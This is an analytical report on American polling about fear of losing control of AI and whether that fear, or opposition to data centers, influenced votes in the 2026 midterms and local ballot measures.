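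In the same poll, people 65 and over were slightly more likely than young voters to feel in control of technology. Yet their views of AI hadn't softened as other voters' had, and most still felt afraid or concerned or just didn't like it. Feeling in control didn't make voters relaxed about the companies either, as 52 percent called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019. The 79 percent and 20 percent figures therefore don't measure how many people fear losing control of AI.

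Academic surveys can also obscure this fear by averaging it with other fears. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to rate their agreement with four statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They combined the answers into one measure of how risky each person thought AI was.

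| Statement, shortened | US average | UK average |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 5.10 | 5.07 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.83 | 4.82 |
| Military AI can escalate conflicts by accident | 5.21 | 5.00 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 5.48 | 5.40 |
| All four combined | 5.15 | 5.07 |

Someone who answers 7 on jobs and the military and 3 on the other two statements gets the same score, 5, as someone who does the reverse, although the two fear different things. The statement about control drew the least agreement in both countries, and even that one is about who makes decisions in people's lives, not about a system that resists correction.

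Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wanted a measure of general wariness, so this isn't a flaw in their study. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. The scale's reliability score (Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1) was 0.82 in the American sample, which for four items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.5. People with high scores also reacted more negatively to political campaigns that used chatbots to contact voters. But this doesn't show whether fear of losing control contributed to their reaction, because a person worried only about jobs might have reacted the same way.

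### What headlines and talks can do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

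Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. These effects are modest, given that participants had just read five alarming headlines. Some of the effect may come from reading about AI at all, since the control group read no headlines.

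The evidence on distraction supports the paper's title, though less neatly than the title suggests. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment in June with 4,800 people and found no such effect. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes. A politician who warns about losing control of AI therefore probably won't make voters care less about deepfakes or jobs, though the experiments don't show how long any of the effects last.

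A longer argument might change people's fear more than a headline does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who were asked, before and after the event, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

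The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four of the 89 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them.

These results are hard to apply to voters, because hardly any voters would choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title. The audience started at 50.5 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure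 to agree with the speaker, even anonymously. There was no comparison group, and the second survey came right after the event, so some people may have changed their minds again soon afterward. The result for newcomers is the most interesting one for a campaign, but it is based on only 15 people.

### The warnings and incidents of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, incidents involving AI agents, warnings from people in the industry and public protests gave Americans new reasons to worry. If these events frightened the public, polls taken in the fall should show more fear than polls taken in the spring.

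| Subject | Before | After | Same pollster and question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |
| Concern about AI ending the human race | 45% of adults (YouGov, March–April) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (YouGov, September) | Yes, but results for different groups |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (Associated Press and NORC, October) | No |
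| Extinction or survival | 27% think extinction likely (*The Argument*, May–June) | 73% concerned about survival (Quinnipiac, September) | No |

Comparing results from different pollsters can lead to opposite conclusions. The figures on the speed of AI development, from YouGov (2026) and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), make it look as if Americans calmed down, while the figures on extinction and survival make it look as if fear nearly tripled.

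Quinnipiac's question about harm is the cleanest comparison. For two separate polls, the difference that chance alone could plausibly produce is about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people surveyed. The March poll had 1,397 people, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. If the September poll was about as large, the formula gives 3.7 points, and weighting would push that higher. The actual change was 2 points, and downward. Quinnipiac University Poll itself called the result "little changed".

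The larger shift came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 to 55 percent, far more than chance would normally produce. Quinnipiac University Poll shows that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent in the same period. Concern about jobs is therefore a more likely explanation than fear of rogue agents for why Americans soured on AI, at least up to spring 2026.

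A general question about harm could miss a rise in the specific fear of losing control, and other pollsters found growing unease. YouGov wrote in September that concerns about AI were rising quickly. In December, Pew's *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more Americans were worried about AI moving too fast. But it also found that young adults were driving a rise in concerns about education and the environment, which have little to do with agents escaping control.

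The most striking change is the 19-point rise since 2023 in the share of liberals who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than 9 points. But the polls were three years apart, so some of the rise may predate the summer. Democrats, a group that largely overlaps with liberals, were already at 52 percent in the spring. The 2026 events may well have frightened liberals, but no national comparison from before and after them shows a rise in the fear of losing control that clearly exceeds sampling error.

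### Shallow, manufactured or reasonable?

One view is that the fear is shallow, and people repeat it to pollsters without meaning much by it. Some of the best evidence for this is Jain's finding that only about 2 percent of voters in *The Argument*'s survey both thought extinction from AI likely and ranked AI among their two most important issues. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some answers on the subject might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked.

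However, these answers vary less than pseudo-opinions should. In YouGov's polls, the share of people concerned that AI could end the human race stayed between 36 and 46 percent for three years, and support for a pause persisted through several changes in question wording. The steadiness is partly misleading, because concern fell among the young and rose among the old, and these changes largely canceled out. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, as Meier and Campbell did, to find out whether individuals hold firm opinions.

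Others think the industry has manufactured the fear. A commentator in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that AI executives find it cheaper to talk about a hypothetical catastrophe than to fix the harm their products already do. This may be true of some executives' motives, but it is harder to square with public opinion, since 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Executives could still have spread the fear, because people may believe a warning from someone they distrust, particularly when it seems to go against that person's interests. But if executives meant to draw attention away from present harms, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that they failed.

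The fear can also be reasonable without being intense. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who call talk of existential risk fearmongering, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By that logic, people can take even an unlikely catastrophe seriously and still worry more about the rent. Most of the polling seems consistent with this. Many Americans appear to hold the fear sincerely but seldom think about it.

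Campaigners want to know whether they can get people to think more about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily picture themselves in the story. They found more promise in messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work in communications and advocacy, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a professional interest in new messages. If they are right, a candidate who wants to win votes on AI would do better to talk about topics like jobs than about losing control of it.

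## Does the fear decide how people vote?

Very few Americans seem to have chosen a candidate in 2026 because they feared losing control of AI. When voters had to name the one thing that mattered most, between 1 and 3 percent named AI or data centers. In some surveys, about half of people said AI data centers mattered to their vote, but they could give every other issue a high rating too, so their answers don't show that AI swayed them.

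### What voters say they would do

In January 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a candidate in their district who supported regulating AI because its risks are so large. Seventy-six percent preferred that candidate, as did 71 percent of Republicans. More than two years later, the advocacy group Public Citizen cited the figure in an April 2026 memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, which warned lawmakers that siding with the industry put them on the wrong side of public opinion.

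Respondents weren't choosing between real candidates, so they may not vote the way they answered. If they did, supporting AI regulation would be one of the safest positions in American politics. But they heard about only one position, along with a good reason for it, and few people would reject a promise to regulate something dangerous if they didn't have to give up anything in return. On a real ballot, the candidate making that promise also has a party, a record and views on taxes and abortion. A Republican who wants regulation may have to vote for a Democrat to get it, while many of the Democrats among the 76 percent would have voted Democratic anyway.

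A newer survey comes closer to measuring fear of losing control but has no questions about candidates. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it if companies did. The 61 percent is about double the share of Americans who fear loss of control in the strict sense, probably because the question assumes that superintelligence gets built.

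In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) suggested that fear of losing control of AI could sway the midterms. For that to happen, voters would have to connect superintelligence with the candidates on their ballot, which is hard if neither candidate has mentioned it.

Asking people directly how much an issue will affect their vote doesn't solve the problem. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in May how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote. Twenty-six percent said very important, 45 percent somewhat important, and 7 percent not at all important. But people can call an issue "somewhat important" without it changing their vote, and some may feel that responsible voters should care about whatever the interviewer brings up.

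### How AI ranks against other issues

Pollsters get closer to a voter's priorities when they ask about many issues at once. In March 2026, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how concerned they were about a list of issues. These are some of the results:

| Issue | Extremely or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 86% |
| Healthcare | 81% |
| Gas prices | 80% |
| Unemployment | 73% |
| Gun violence | 69% |
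| AI | 66% |
| Iran getting a nuclear bomb | 66% |
| Antisemitism | 63% |
| Detentions by immigration officers | 62% |

Concern about AI had risen from 56 percent in 2023. It was level with concern about an Iranian bomb, but nine other issues worried more people. Every issue in the table worried more than 60 percent of voters, so the figures don't show which of them would decide a vote.

Most of these voters don't seem to have been thinking about their own jobs, since 69 percent of those in work were unconcerned about losing theirs within five years. Fox concluded that voters worried more about AI's overall influence, which could include losing control of it but also many other things.

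AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), also from March, it ranked 30th of 40 issues. The firm used maxdiff, a method in which people typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important. AI was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked, so it may have ranked higher by November, but it started far from the top.

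Other issues still dominated the last weeks of the campaign. In an October poll, about 8 in 10 voters counted the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds counted healthcare and the war in Iran (Peoples and Sanders, 2026, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*). In an NBC News poll that month, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country.

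### What voters said in November

In exit polls, people who have just voted report how they voted and why. These polls have an advantage over earlier ones because voters don't have to predict their vote, though they still have to explain it.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) gives more detailed figures from NBC, in which 23 percent called the issue a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a major one. By contrast, only 1 percent of respondents in Cygnal's survey said that AI had driven their vote.

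Here is how those questions compare with others from the weeks around the election.

| Survey | Subject | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers | Rate them as a factor in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | Rate them as a factor in their vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers | Say how much these influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
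| TrueDot, second half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers | Say whether these influenced their vote at all, then how much | 33% influenced |
| NBC October poll | AI data centers | Name the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot | Data centers | Name the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI | Choose what drove their vote | 1% |

The AP Voter Poll is by far the largest of these, with about 80,000 voters surveyed across all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The share who called AI data centers crucial was well below the shares for government corruption and the cost of living.

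The first two rows of the table may not be independent evidence. In 2025, one company, SSRS, polled for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC (CBS News, 2025). If the outlets shared interviews again in 2026, that would explain why NBC's 23 percent for "crucial" is so close to the Associated Press' figure.

Most of the gap between 56 percent and 1 percent arises because voters rated each issue in NBC's exit poll but chose only one in Cygnal's survey. In NBC's poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor in their vote, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement, and 56 percent AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues. A voter who chose the cost of living in Cygnal's survey may also have cared about AI, but wouldn't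 be counted in the 1 percent.

The wording of the question also affects the results. In late October, the pollster TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters, randomly split into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked "how much" only if they said yes. The extra question cut the share of people who reported an influence from 57 to 33 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between groups of this size.

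OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably hoped to hear that data centers weren't hurting anyone's chances, but its interests can't easily explain the gap between the high and low figures, because the same pollster produced both. Lundry thinks many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if an interviewer asks how much it mattered, and many will also say it didn't matter if they get the chance. If this tendency inflated the exit poll's 56 percent to the same degree, the real figure would be about 32 percent.

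The questions also covered different subjects. Cygnal's result is about AI, while TrueDot asked about data centers. Lundry gives the subject of the NBC exit poll question as "AI and data centers", but Reason gives it as "AI data centers". A voter who was very afraid of losing control of AI but had no opinion about data centers could truthfully have said yes to the first wording and no to the second.

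None of these questions separates fear of losing control of AI from other concerns about it. Even Cygnal's 1 percent would include people who voted on jobs, deepfakes or children's use of chatbots. Opinions on data centers are a poor measure of this fear, because they can change while opinions on AI stay the same. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), opposition rose 12 points in four months, while the share of people who expected AI to affect the country negatively didn't change significantly.

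### Was it an AI election?

Commentators disagreed about what the exit polls meant. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Christian Britschgi, writing in Reason, called the midterms a data center election "after all". He dismissed the objection that only 3 percent of voters had named data centers as the country's most important issue, arguing that practically nobody would have named them in 2024. Lundry, who tracked the local ballot measures, called the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part of the problem that voters could see.

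Britschgi and Lundry disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both think voters disliked data centers largely because they expected higher electricity bills. If so, the exit poll results on data centers partly measured concern about the cost of living, which the polls also counted separately.

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans after taking a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These wins are weak evidence that this or any other part of their platform won them votes, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats in general.

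A better comparison is between Democrats who campaigned heavily on data centers and Democrats who didn't. Reason reports that those who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse. Britschgi attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. That is plausible, but campaigns don't choose their advertisements at random. Democrats in conservative districts have more reason to pick an issue on which Republican voters agree with them, and they would probably have got fewer votes than other Democrats whatever they advertised.

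Before election day, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly with voters. The operatives may have had good evidence, because campaigns often test messages before paying to broadcast them. But they also had reasons to promote their own strategy or criticize their opponents'.

### How many votes could it move?

Even a very small group of voters can change a result if the race is close enough. Suppose that 1 percent of voters decide on AI. Without the issue they would have split evenly between the two candidates, but because of it they split 70 to 30. The effect on the margin is

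change in margin = s × (gap after − gap before),

where s is the share of voters who decide on AI and each gap is one candidate's share of that group minus the other's. Here, that is 1 percent × (40 − 0), or 0.4 points. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 3,000 people would have decided on AI, 2,100 of them for one candidate and 900 for the other, a net gain of 1,200 votes.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of an even split. By the fall of 2026, worry about AI was more common among Democrats, so the group might have favored the Democrat anyway. If it would have split 65 to 35, moving to 70 to 30 changes the margin by 1 percent × (40 − 30), or 0.1 points, which is 300 votes instead of 1,200. The effect also depends on where the extra votes come from, because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while one who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by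 one.

The next table reverses the calculation. It shows what share of voters would have had to base their vote on AI, splitting 70 to 30 instead of evenly, to produce a shift as large as the winner's margin.

| Race | Winning margin | Share who would have to decide on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California's 13th House district, 2024 | 0.09 points | 0.2% |
| Florida Senate, 2018 | 0.12 points | 0.3% |
| Colorado's 3rd House district, 2022 | 0.17 points | 0.4% |
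| Nevada Senate, 2022 | 0.78 points | 2% |
| Ohio Senate, 2026 | About 5 points | 12.5% |

If it leaned toward the loser, a group of 1 percent of voters could have tipped the first three races but not the other two. Races as close as the first three are rare. In 2024, three of the 435 House contests finished within 0.4 points. A few seats can decide who controls the House when the parties are nearly tied, but in 2026 the Democrats won about 255 seats, about 37 more than they needed.

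Ohio is the most interesting case, because the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements tying Senator Jon Husted to data centers. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Brown. But the issue could have accounted for the whole margin only if about one Ohio voter in eight had decided on it and those voters had split 70 to 30 instead of evenly.

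By the same formula, most of the 23 percent of voters who told NBC in exit polls that AI and data centers were crucial can't have meant that the issue changed their vote. If all of them had decided on that issue, with the same 70 to 30 split, the margin would have moved by 9.2 points. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, Democrats led the vote for the House by 53 to 44 percent, or 9 points. The issue would then account for the entire Democratic lead, leaving nothing for prices, the war in Iran or President Trump, even though 60 percent of the same voters disapproved of his performance.

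The effect of fearing loss of control is smaller still. Roughly a third of Americans told Quinnipiac that autonomous agents worried them more than human misuse. If the same share of the voters who decided on AI had runaway systems in mind, the effect would fall from 0.4 to about 0.13 points. This is a guess, since people who vote on AI may fear loss of control more than the average American does. Even if all of them had it in mind, the effect would be only 0.4 points.

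### Experiments with invented candidates

A randomized experiment could show whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes, because it doesn't rely on people to explain their own choices. The usual design is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented candidates whose party, age, occupation and policies vary at random, then repeat the task with new pairs. Because the policies are assigned at random, researchers can work out how much each one adds to a candidate's chance of winning.

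Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in which the candidates differ over losing control of AI, but researchers have used the method on related questions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people compared two proposals for regulating AI, chose one, and said how strongly they supported each. The proposals varied in whether they would make people safer from AI harms or promote technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether regulation would be national or international.

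This experiment can show what kind of regulation people want, and it makes them weigh safety against innovation instead of just agreeing that safety is good. But regulations don't belong to a party, and participants didn't have to give up a preferred candidate to get the regulation they wanted. "AI harms" could also mean anything from a biased hiring program to a system that nobody can shut down.

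*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) examines how candidates and parties use AI themselves. In one of its experiments, 1,985 participants read about campaigns using AI for internal management, for contacting voters or for deception, such as inventing videos. People especially disliked the deceptive uses, and support for stricter regulation rose, but parties that engaged in them didn't become significantly less popular, even among their opponents. This shows that people can disapprove of a use of AI and want rules against it without holding it against a party, though the finding isn't about loss of control.

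If someone does run the missing experiment, the effect it finds could be much larger than the effect in a general election. For example, candidates who promise strict controls on advanced AI might win 56 percent of their pairings and candidates who oppose controls 44 percent, a difference of 12 points. But people in these experiments often choose between two candidates of the same party, and then have little else to go on. In a general election, most voters have already settled on a party. If only one voter in ten were open to changing sides, and the promise had the full effect on those voters and none on anyone else, it would shift the margin by 1.2 points. That assumes voters hear about the promise, which participants in an experiment can hardly miss.

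### Do voters follow their party instead?

When voters share their candidate's opinions on AI, they may have chosen the candidate because of those opinions, or adopted the opinions after choosing the candidate. An exit poll can't show which came first, because pollsters interview each voter only once.

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tried to separate the two explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people from before and after an issue became prominent. If voters act on the issue, their earlier opinions should predict who later changes candidates. If they follow politicians, their earlier choice of candidate should predict who later changes opinions.

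Lenz found that people adopted their candidate's view on an issue much more often than they chose a candidate because of the issue. One of his cases was the 2000 presidential campaign, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market and Al Gore attacked the idea. As the campaign went on, people's opinions on the proposal lined up more closely with their choice of candidate, largely because people learned where the candidates stood and then adopted their own candidate's view. This closer match could be mistaken for proof that the issue was moving votes. Meier and Campbell had seen signs of voters adopting their candidate's views in Syracuse in 1972.

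Something similar may be true of AI. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that Americans' opinions of data centers changed when a pollster associated the projects with Trump. Fear of extinction also grew among liberals but not conservatives, which fits, although liberals may have been reacting to Trump more than following anyone. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes a survey for a climate group in which Democrats' advantage on data centers among voters in contested districts grew from nothing in August to 21 points by election day. Either the issue won the party new supporters or its existing supporters came to trust it on the issue.

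Voters' opinions on other subjects make the second explanation more likely. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters preferred Democrats on every issue in NBC's exit poll except immigration. Voters who weighed each issue separately would be unlikely to favor the same party on nearly all of them, so these answers look more like a general judgment on the party in power. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, found that people who voted Democratic were united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

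Republicans, though, didn't simply follow Trump on data centers. He was perhaps the only national politician who still spoke well of them, according to Reason, yet 62 percent of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having one in their community. They may have followed Republicans in their own states, such as Governor Abbott, or worried about their electricity bills on their own. But they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, as CBS News noted, which fits Lenz's broader finding that voters rarely abandon a politician over a policy, even a prominent one.

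Lenz also found that voters respond to how well things went while a politician was in charge, so a serious AI accident that the government had failed to prevent might change many votes, and more than any warning would.

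## Were the 2026 votes against data centers also votes about losing control of AI?

Fear of losing control of AI probably explains only a small part of the vote against data centers in November 2026. Opponents mostly talk about electricity bills, water, noise and politicians who don't listen. A general dislike of AI, which is different from a fear of losing control, may have made them more willing to vote no.

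### The 41 contests

According to Mills, voters approved 27 local measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or made way for them. Opponents of development won these 40 votes and lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Lundry counted 47 measures in 10 states, with Harwood again the only defeat. Both counts include 13 proposals in favor of data centers, so they differ only in the number of restrictive measures. It isn't always obvious which measures should be counted. According to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the 41 include a Kansas ban on certain battery storage systems, and a few of Lundry's 47 set rules for large developments without mentioning data centers.

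Ohio held 21 of the 47 contests, and *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls it the epicenter of the movement. The 47 contests drew about 260,000 votes, 73 percent of them for the restrictive side, and produced headlines about a national revolt. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms, so these contests involved a tiny part of the electorate. They also probably took place where opponents were unusually well organized.

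In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the city council rezoned four parcels of land in February, about 546 acres in all, from rural residential to light industrial. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a developer wanted to build a $6 billion data center there. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529. The deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80 percent of voters still chose to overturn each of the four rezonings.

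The vote still mattered after the project collapsed, because the rezoning would have stayed in place for the next developer. Voters in Monterey Park, California, similarly banned data centers in June, after the developer had withdrawn in March. A local campaigner told Governing that the ban would stop future city councils from changing their minds, even if developers paid to get friendlier candidates elected.

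In Harwood, about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted turned down a proposal to put large industrial projects through an outside review and a public hearing. That was hardly an endorsement of data centers, which the ballot wording didn't mention. Lundry's averages show how much the type of measure mattered:

| What the measure did | Measures | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
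| Asked for voters' opinion, without legal force | 10 | 81% |
| Decided on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Banned data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Paused construction | 7 | 74% |
| Banned data centers above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Set a procedure without mentioning data centers | 5 | 51% |

The restrictive side averaged 76 percent of the vote when the words "data center" were on the ballot and 64 percent when they weren't. Without Harwood, the second figure would be about 69 percent. Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture. They could be picturing a noisy building behind the school or an AI system they don't trust, and the vote counts don't show which.

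Most of the bans with a limit set it at 25 megawatts of power, which applies equally to a building that trains AI and one that streams films. The drafters, at least, were therefore regulating electricity use rather than AI, which is a small hint about what the votes meant.

### What opponents say they object to

By the midterms, opposition to data centers had spread beyond the towns where companies wanted to build them. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Other surveys are more useful for finding out why people were opposed.

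In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 adults about data centers and let those opposed explain why in their own words. The Conversation reports that 28 percent cited environmental damage, including one person who feared that a data center would drain the region's water reserves. Another 15 percent cited quality of life, such as noise or the view. The researchers didn't suggest any answers, so people who mainly feared runaway AI were free to say so.

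TrueDot's October survey found a different order of worries about data centers, with higher electricity bills first at 23 percent, followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer results that emphasize bills, which it could offer to help pay, over the dangers of its product. But other pollsters found the same concern about cost. In December 2025, Change Research (2026) found 65 percent of voters very concerned about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices, and University of Houston polling found that 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

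Researchers disagree about whether electricity bills are the main complaint. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), a Harvard post about an April poll, argues that many Americans care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices. That would help explain why someone might oppose a data center nearby but not one in the next state, even if both raised electricity prices.

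People worry most about water where it is scarce. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists who joined forces over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged permits for wells that would supply millions of gallons of water to a $165 billion data center complex. Farmers there were worried about their water rights, and they would have been worried regardless of what the water was used to cool.

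Some of the anger was about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, Texas, who said rural voters saw the same people closing their schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers". In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent of voters approved a measure requiring developers of very large data centers to post a bond before seeking a tax break. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had backed a measure giving them a say over any new tax district above $10 million.

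Some of the opposition was about who gets to decide. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out their village's deal for two data centers and a gas plant, also by about 80 percent. These voters felt they had lost control of their village council, rather than of AI.

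### Was a data center a stand-in for AI?

Some commentators think local complaints only partly explain the votes. Heffernan (2026), in *Trump?*, an opinion piece for *The New Republic*, argues that the revolt was about more than water bills and that the AI industry had failed to persuade the country. Americans can't vote on whether a company trains a more powerful AI system, but some could vote on the data center where it would do so, which gave those who wanted to slow AI down one of their few ways to show it.

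Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, made a more careful version of this argument at the *Newsweek* webinar. He thought people's views of data centers were influenced by wider anxieties about AI, which he connected to years of distrust of technology companies, particularly social media companies. He also thought AI executives had worsened these anxieties by publicly warning about job losses and other risks. But he cautioned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational.

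He pointed out that both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning places voted to restrict data centers. This doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because Democrats and Republicans both pay electricity bills and worry about AI. His point is also about places, and individual voters did differ by party. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, 25 points more than the share of Republicans who did.

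CBS News also found that voters' views of data centers were connected to their views of AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a similar link when the public was still closely divided on data centers. Overall, 36 percent supported one in their community and 32 percent opposed it. Among people with a favorable view of AI, 52 percent supported one and 21 percent opposed it.

The link between opinions of AI and opinions of data centers is real, but it could have several causes. Liking AI may make people more willing to live near a data center, or a fight over a data center may make them like AI less. Democrats also tend to be more negative about both, which would produce a link even if neither opinion affected the other. And the surveys measured only general opinion of AI, not fear of losing control of it.

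Dislike of AI can't explain all of the opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area, while 39 percent expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. Even if all of that 39 percent opposed a local data center, another 22 percent of adults, more than a third of all opponents, opposed one without expecting AI's effect to be negative.

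The ceiling is lower for loss of control. About a third of Americans told Quinnipiac that autonomous agents concerned them more than human misuse of AI. Even if all of them were among Gallup's seven in ten opponents, they would make up less than half of the opponents. This ceiling is generous because it assumes that everyone who fears runaway agents opposes a local data center, and even those who do may have other reasons.

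Annenberg found that local opposition rose while views of AI stayed flat, which is also hard to explain by growing fear. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. Still, people who already feared AI may have only gradually connected it with data centers, so opposition could have grown even if fear didn't.

A better test is whether opposition depends on where a data center would be built. An AI system that escaped human control would be no more dangerous to the town with the data center than to anywhere else, so people who oppose data centers for that reason should oppose them everywhere. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40 percent supported data centers nationally and 40 percent opposed them, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. The 25-point gap between national and local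 opposition seems to reflect concern about living near one.

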